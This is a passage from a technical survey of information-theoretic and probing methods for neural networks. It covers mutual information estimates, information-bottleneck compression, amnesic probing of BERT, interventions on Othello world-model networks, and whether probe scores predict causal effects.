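$$I(X;\,wX+\varepsilon)=\frac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{w^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

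With $w=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this is 3.3 bits. Dividing the weight by ten and multiplying the next layer's weight by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but reduces the information in the hidden unit to 0.5 bits. Saxe and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that networks with identical outputs can have very different values of mutual information. Mutual information is no longer invariant under invertible changes of coordinates, the property that made it attractive for comparing layers.

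The objection is weaker if the noise is part of the network, because shrinking the activations would then damage the output. If a researcher adds noise only for the measurement, it doesn't affect the network's computation, and the researcher can choose any noise level. The data processing inequality can also fail in this case, because the next layer computes its activations from clean values. Its noisy version may therefore carry more information about the input than the noisy version of the layer before.

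The noise level can also determine whether compression appears. In the tanh network of Goldfeld and colleagues, raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.01 left only very mild compression, though the activations still clustered. The stronger noise made inputs with the same label hard to tell apart from the start, so training mainly moved the clusters apart, which raises the information.

### Auxiliary networks for input information

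In *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets* (2019), Elad, Haviv and colleagues trained critics to estimate $I(X;H+\varepsilon)$, adding noise only for the measurement. They wanted to train each layer directly on the bottleneck objective, so they needed an estimate they could differentiate with respect to the layer's weights. The true value grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero, but MINE's estimate did not, and training often failed to converge.

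The reason is that the critic's task is hard. It receives an input and a noisy activation vector and must determine whether the vector came from that input. The easiest way is to run the input through the layers and compare the result with the vector, but an ordinary critic would have to learn those layers from scratch. Elad and colleagues therefore put a copy of the layers inside the critic. On a three-layer network with random weights, the estimate from this redesigned critic fell steadily as the noise increased and diverged as the noise approached zero.

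This check is only qualitative. MINE can also give very large values when the true information is finite, as in the earlier example of a target with a million values, so an estimate that diverges at zero noise may still be inaccurate at the noise levels used in training. Elad and colleagues did not compare their estimates with a known finite value.

Training layer by layer on the bottleneck objective gave 98.09% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 97.73% for ordinary training and 97.77% without the penalty on input information. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figures were 61.75%, 58.23% and 60.59%. Elad and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the bottleneck principle. They show that for a linear layer with Gaussian inputs, the penalty is smallest when all weights are zero, so it acts much like a penalty on large weights. We therefore can't tell from the accuracies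 how much of the benefit comes from discarding information and how much from keeping weights small.

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) instead use the auxiliary network for compression. They add noise inside the network being studied, as Goldfeld and colleagues did, and train an autoencoder to reduce each input to a few numbers. They then estimate the mutual information between the reduced inputs and reduced activations with a nearest-neighbour method. If the data have only a few degrees of freedom and the reduction is invertible on them, it doesn't change the mutual information.

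Butakov and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of blurred spots and rectangles with known mutual information, using 5,000 samples. After compression, the weighted nearest-neighbour estimator (WKL in the earlier benchmark) followed the true values best. The classical estimators failed completely on the uncompressed images. They also ran MINE without compression, using a critic as complex as their autoencoder, and preferred their own method.

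The compression could lose little information in those tests, because two or four numbers described each image completely. Nothing guarantees this on real data. Butakov and colleagues prove that even the linear compression with the smallest squared error can destroy all the information of interest. If one coordinate has a large variance but is irrelevant to the target, and another has a small variance but determines the target, compressing to one number keeps the wrong coordinate. For handwritten digits, they cite an estimate of 12 or 13 degrees of freedom, but they reduced both the images and the activations to four numbers.

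With these settings, a five-layer digit classifier showed no clear large-scale compression phase. The information about the input rose and fell several times, and the number of reversals seemed to vary between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, though Butakov and colleagues present this connection as tentative. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both of the original phases in a four-layer classifier of the same digits. The two results need not conflict, because plots from different estimators show different things even when their axes have the same labels, as Geiger stresses in a review.

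### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still interpret such curves in the original way. *Understanding the role of autoencoders for stiff dynamical systems using information theory* (2025) divides the training of its autoencoders into fitting and compression phases. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) followed two image classifiers over 1,000 epochs, using each layer's entropy in place of its mutual information with the previous layer. The entropy rose and then fell, and the paper concludes from this that an objective for training single layers should include a compression term. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, a finite entropy again depends on how one measures it. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teaches that finite values in these plots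 generally require an extra choice, such as binning or added noise.

Networks with discrete activations need no such choice. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer's information about the input is the entropy of its binary pattern, so a fall in that entropy is a real loss of information. To keep the counting estimate reliable, they considered layers of at most ten units for 10,000 test images. An earlier study had used layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns, far too many to estimate the entropy reliably from its 60,000 images.

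A large majority of the experiments showed compression, with the information at the end of training at least 25% below its maximum. One layer in a digit classifier ended only slightly above $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits, which suggests that it had settled on roughly one pattern per digit. So the compression that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described can occur, although in the trajectories that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest at the first epoch, with no rise before it fell.

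Compression was not consistently linked to better performance. Across tasks and architectures, the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, where a negative value means that networks with more compressed layers tended to be more accurate. On the 12-digit patterns from the original experiment, the two layers narrow enough for reliable estimates gave correlations of 0.50 and 0.55, so more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can compress by dropping irrelevant detail or by dropping what the task needs, and the total amount of input information it keeps doesn't distinguish the two.

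Another way to avoid the infinity is to measure how well a probe can reconstruct the input. For a Gaussian variable, a linear reconstruction that explains a share $R^2$ of the variance implies $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$ bits, which is 3.3 bits at $R^2=0.99$, 6.6 bits at 0.9999 and infinite at 1, while $R^2$ stays finite. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use $R^2$ for nine image classifiers in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* and present it as a form of usable information that depends on the probe. $R^2$ gives more weight to directions in which the input varies more.

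The probe measures how much of its immediate input each layer preserves, not how much of the original image survives. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of its input, so the probe only has to reconstruct patches. This keeps it small enough for large networks, and a linear probe can be solved exactly without gradient training. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, $R^2$ was close to 1 at the start of seven of the nine networks but only 0.1 to 0.4 in their final layers. The number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels, predicted $R^2$ better than the nominal ratio of inputs to outputs. Where the variance-based ratio was below 1, the probe recovered nearly all of the layer's input, however deep the layer.

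Comparing a trained layer with a randomly initialised layer of the same shape separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Trained layers preserved more of the input than random ones in some networks and less in others. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions to which the trained weights respond (their singular vectors) raised $R^2$ in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of those responses (the singular values) tended to lower it, as did copying the trained layer's share of inactive units. Training therefore has some effects that help a layer preserve its input and others that hinder it, and which are stronger depends on the network.

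## Does a high estimate show that the network uses the information?

A layer can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two units, and every weight leading out of one of them is zero. A probe can read both units, but the network's output depends on only one. The probe's estimate can't show this, because the probe has no access to the computation after that layer.

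It is easy to confuse four claims about a layer, and an estimate bears on each of them differently.

| Claim | What the estimate contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The layer carries information about the target | A clearly positive value on new examples supports this for the kind of input tested | A sound test |
| The layer carries no such information | A low value does not establish this | An upper limit from another source |
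| Training put the information there | Nothing by itself | The same probe on an untrained network |
| The output depends on the information | Nothing by itself | An experiment that changes the layer |

### Presence and absence

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, distinguishes three degrees of evidence. Weak decodability means a probe works on new inputs of the kind it was trained on. Strong decodability means it still works, without retraining, on inputs altered to change the target. Steerability means changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the robot's actions the way a real change in the input would.

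The information can also come entirely from something correlated with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A layer that stores only frequency carries some information about part of speech, so a positive estimate would be correct, but it would not show that the layer represents part of speech.

Garg looked for such a substitute in a network trained on Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs it encloses. The baseline recorded where players had placed discs and ignored the flips. When a linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty, adding the network's activations to this baseline changed accuracy by −0.001. When it classified them as mine, theirs or empty, adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18. A record of placements therefore explains why a linear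 probe can read absolute colour, but not why it can read whose disc is on a square.

A low estimate may reflect the probe's limits, as in the XOR example, or the data it was trained on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe for truth trained only on episodes involving an ally collapsed at one layer, but a linear probe trained on mixed episodes recovered the same bit perfectly.

Showing that information is absent requires an upper bound on the mutual information, which the data processing inequality sometimes provides. For example, we can conclude without a probe that the vector at a token in a left-to-right model carries no information about anything independent of the text so far, such as a coin tossed after the text was written.

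### What training added

*Emergent World Representations* trained a network to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, and measured the effect of training by comparing it with the same network with random weights. The lowest error rate of a nonlinear probe for the colour of each square was 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. For a linear probe, the lowest rates were 20.4% and 26.7%, which is much less evidence that training had an effect.

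If the random network maps different games to different activations, training changed only how easily a probe can extract the information about the board, not how much there is.

A baseline also needs checking. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and only 34% to 37% on a random one. Always answering "empty" would be right about half the time, so the probes on the random network were probably not trained properly. Accuracy is still higher on the trained network, but by less than these figures suggest.

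### Properties that the task cannot need

Even if training did make a property easier to read, the network's task may not have required that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They extracted the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense from a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Tense is constant in these pairs, so it can't help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on equally many pairs from the full collection, then probed both sets for tense. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

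The probes did about equally well on both sets. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy on tense was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on mixed pairs, where chance is 50%. Across four architectures and three properties, removing the need for a property never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points. The rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences, but so few seem unlikely to explain results this close.

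Most of the readable information came from an earlier stage of training, in which the networks' initial word vectors were trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense for the same recurrent architecture fell from 82% to 61%. A baseline for one stage of training therefore has to keep the results of the earlier stages. Even with random word vectors, accuracy was between 61% and 71% for all the properties, again whether or not the property could help with the task.

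In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, $a$ or $b$, and the researchers inserted the letter $c$ into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the $c$ well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. The probe was less accurate when the network had fewer hidden units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

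### Removing a property from BERT

These experiments show that a network can encode information its task does not need, but not whether a particular trained network uses a particular property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's last layer, from which the model predicts words, and measuring how the model's behaviour changed.

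1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the directions that the classifier ignores.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until one scores within a point of always giving the most common label.
4. Predict words from what remains.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict. All values in the table are percentages, except the number of directions removed, which is out of 768.

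| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
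| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not used. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing them did not harm word prediction. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. For dependency labels, the comparison is not very informative, because the removal left only 30 directions and even the random control destroyed most of the performance.

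Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to word prediction (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, with p = 0.871). This result depends on using raw accuracy, which ignores how common the labels are. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation between the probe's gain over that baseline and the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either figure. The phrase boundaries still show that a good probe score doesn't guarantee use, but the claim that scores are unrelated to use has much weaker support.

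Whether BERT uses a property can also depend on the setting. When the researchers masked the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends. Removing random directions instead gave 57.5% and 57.3%, so the boundaries now made a small contribution. For dependency labels in this setting, the procedure nominally removed 820 directions, although the vectors have only 768. Word accuracy was 4.67% after either targeted or random removal, as one would expect if nothing was left in the vectors.

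### Changing the board in an Othello network

One can also change a property's value, rather than remove it, and check whether the output changes to match. *Emergent World Representations* did this with one square of the board in a game in progress. Starting at a middle layer, the researchers adjusted the activations at the last move until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. They then let the next layer compute and adjusted its activations the same way, continuing through the final layer. Finally, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

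The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. For boards that legal play could never produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. General damage to the activations would not have produced the right moves for a new board, so the network's predictions depend on something that the probe reads.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same by adding a linear probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. But the board does not fully explain the network's computation. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Intervening on the board representation still worked in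 endgames, with 0.11 errors, so the network may combine several methods.

A network may also use the information at some layers but not at others. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, changed the encoded board at a single layer of an eight-layer network and compared the resulting move scores with those for the intended board. The intervention worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though a linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. The network has probably already used the board to work out its moves by then, and the probe can still read what remains. One-layer networks also encoded the board linearly and predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, but changing their encoded board did not change the moves accordingly.

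Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy. High accuracy in more models strengthens the case that training on moves produces an encoding of the board. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks show why each model must still be tested to see whether it uses that encoding.

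### What interventions can get wrong

Removing a property can remove others that correlate with it. Suppose a layer holds two fair bits, $a$ and $c$, that agree 90% of the time, and the output depends only on $c$. To remove $a$, amnesic probing first removes the direction that holds it. A classifier can still predict $a$ from $c$ with 90% accuracy, so the procedure removes $c$ as well. The network's accuracy then falls to chance, although it never used $a$.

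Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing a property also removed other useful information by supplying the property's correct value and retraining the output step. Word accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also removed other useful information.

Removal can also miss information. In the XOR example, the procedure would stop immediately and remove nothing, because its classifiers are linear. Later layers may restore what an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probe accuracy in later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points.

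An intervention can have no effect for several reasons, even when the network uses the information. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that changing one layer along a probe's direction did not alter a language model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the change had faded within a few layers. Changing a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The best F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were near 0.6, but intervening on the features the probes had found produced the intended animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The paper notes that several features might contribute to the choice, in which case one would have to change all of them.

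An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues warn that activations which never occur naturally can switch on pathways the network does not normally use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), who cite this warning in *Pretty Linear Liars*, reduced the risk by copying values from one real input to another. Whether an intervention appears to succeed also depends on how success is measured. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined interventions that remove language-specific directions from multilingual models. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose most where the models stopped answering in the language of the question. When the researchers counted only correct answers in the right language, the most accurate version did worse than the unmodified model.

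### Do probe scores predict causal effects?

If scores predicted effects reliably, researchers could save themselves the interventions. The experiment by Emneby and colleagues shows why the probe with the lowest loss can be a poor guide. They fitted linear probes for numerical targets by least squares, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

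$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance of the activations}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an unrelated direction with standard deviation 0.001 typically gets a weight of about 11. A penalty of 10,000 reduces that to about 0.00001.

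The researchers tested the probes on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth. In each intervention, they copied the component of the activations along the probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. For comparison, they searched directly for the direction that gave the best intervention results.

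| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Probe's squared error | Intervention's squared error | Angle to the direction found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Found by intervention | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

An error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. Held-out data would have exposed the problem on Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38 on new examples, against 0.28 for the penalised probe. It would not have done so on the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe had the lower error on new examples (0.0004, against 0.005), even though steering with it had virtually no effect. The unpenalised probe therefore gave the tighter lower bound on mutual information there, by about 1.2 nats per independent coordinate if the errors are Gaussian.

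In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 92% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using intervention results, and even the best probes gave only partial control, so the penalty cannot replace the causal test.

Other recent results range from no relation to a moderate one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into many separate features and compared the features that a truth probe weights most with the features that drive the output. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Switching off features in both sets changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe favoured and 1% for random features. The probe was better than chance at finding features that affect the output,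 but most of the features it favoured had little effect.

Probe scores are also a weak guide to the best layer for an intervention. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers of speech models by probe accuracy and by the benefit of steering. The rank correlation was 0.004 for speaker sex or gender in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT. One reason for weak correlations is that scores barely vary between layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUC for each concept and model varied by at most 0.04 across the layers from three-eighths of the depth upwards. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on Chameleon-7B were perfect at every layer, so their scores could not be used to identify layer 5, where changing one direction had an effect of 33 percentage points. On another model,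 BAGEL, probes were at least 99.9% accurate, but a similar intervention had no detectable selective effect.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-Omni at the layer with the best probe score did no better than adding a random direction, while steering at several middle and late layers was about 26 times stronger. Part of that difference may come from changing several layers instead of one. Results also vary by model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models scored relatively well on both decoding and causal influence, while Qwen3 14B often scored reasonably well on decoding but showed little causal influence.

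In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared whole models instead of layers. They probed 32 language models for the grammatical structure of sentences and tested how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical variant. The standard probe's score explained about 5% of the variation between models in this preference, and the relation was not statistically significant. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words such as "himself" and their antecedents gave a significant correlation. A control probe trained on non-grammatical information could also predict results on one grammatical test.

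In the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the crucial link in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose correctly. The two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases, so a probe's score is a poor predictor of grammatical behaviour. This does not show that the models ignore grammatical structure, since a model may use the structure and still fail for another reason.

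### What the output implies about a layer

There is one sound inference between use and presence, and it runs from the output back to the layer. If the input affects the output $O$ only through the layer $H$, then $Y \to X \to H \to O$ is a chain and

$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ I(O;Y).$$

If a network's yes-or-no answers match a fair binary label 90% of the time, they carry at least 0.531 bits about it. A layer must carry at least as much if the answers are computed from it alone, so a probe estimate below 0.531 bits is too low. In a transformer, this condition holds for a layer's vectors at all positions together, but generally not for a single position or attention head.

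The argument also applies to individual inputs. If a network without noise gives different outputs for two inputs, its activations must differ at every layer that all of the input's influence on the output passes through. So if changing only the target in the input changes the output, the activations at such a layer must also change, and no probe is needed to show this.

However, an output can carry information about a target without depending on it. In the example with the correlated bits, the output copies $c$, so it carries 0.531 bits about $a$ even though it is not computed from $a$.

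### Information, knowledge and computation

Systems other than neural networks can also contain information without using it. Suppose a shipping container holds an object and a computer with a camera. The computer finds the object and stores its location. If we repeat this many times with the object in different places, the computer's memory will have high mutual information with the object's location. We could detect this without knowing how the memory encodes the location, or even that it belongs to a computer, so mutual information looks like a promising definition of knowledge.

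But light from the object also falls on the computer's metal case and makes microscopic changes to its surface, so the case may also come to have high mutual information with the object's location. We would hardly say that the case knows where the object is. A computer that maps its own circuits also seems to be learning about itself, yet its mutual information with itself always equals its entropy, and the same is true of a rock. Information is therefore necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because knowledge must also be accessible and useful.

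One reply is that the case may carry less information than it seems to. Many other sources of light disturb its surface, and an observer who doesn't know about them can't separate their effects from the object's. At the extreme, if the surface records the XOR of the object's bit and an unknown fair bit, it carries no information about the object. A related reply is that slight measurement error would make the traces on the case unreadable, but not the record in the memory. Both replies work better for physical objects, where noise is plentiful, than for a frozen network, whose activations a probe can read almost exactly.

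Another reply is that knowledge is just mutual information, and accessibility is a further property. Information is accessible for a goal if having it makes the system better at achieving that goal. Interventions test something close to this, with the network's task as the goal, but in general one would first have to define what counts as a goal. One can measure self-knowledge as the information that one part of the computer, such as its memory, gains about the whole.

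Mutual information is just as limited as a test of whether two networks compute in the same way. In a research sprint, a small team tried using it this way on networks that read five bits. Some networks learned to return the first bit, and others learned to return a fixed random answer for each of the 32 possible inputs. The team expected the networks that memorised random answers to resemble one another more, since there are few ways to memorise a table. For each pair of layers from two networks, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 when each layer determines the other, and averaged the results over all pairs.

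Networks trained on the random answers seemed to keep slightly more of the input and share slightly more information in their final layers, but the results were too messy to support a conclusion. The team blamed the design of the experiment more than the theory behind it. They had set several thresholds arbitrarily, including how close two activation vectors must be to count as equal.

The measure itself is also flawed, because the ratio is 1 for any two layers that keep all 32 inputs apart, whatever the layers compute. The team noticed that averaging over all pairs of layers can make a network score as more similar to another network than to itself. Suppose the 32 inputs are equally likely and a network's three layers carry 5, 5 and 1 bits about them. Its similarity to itself is 0.64, but its similarity to a network that keeps all 5 bits in every layer is 0.73.
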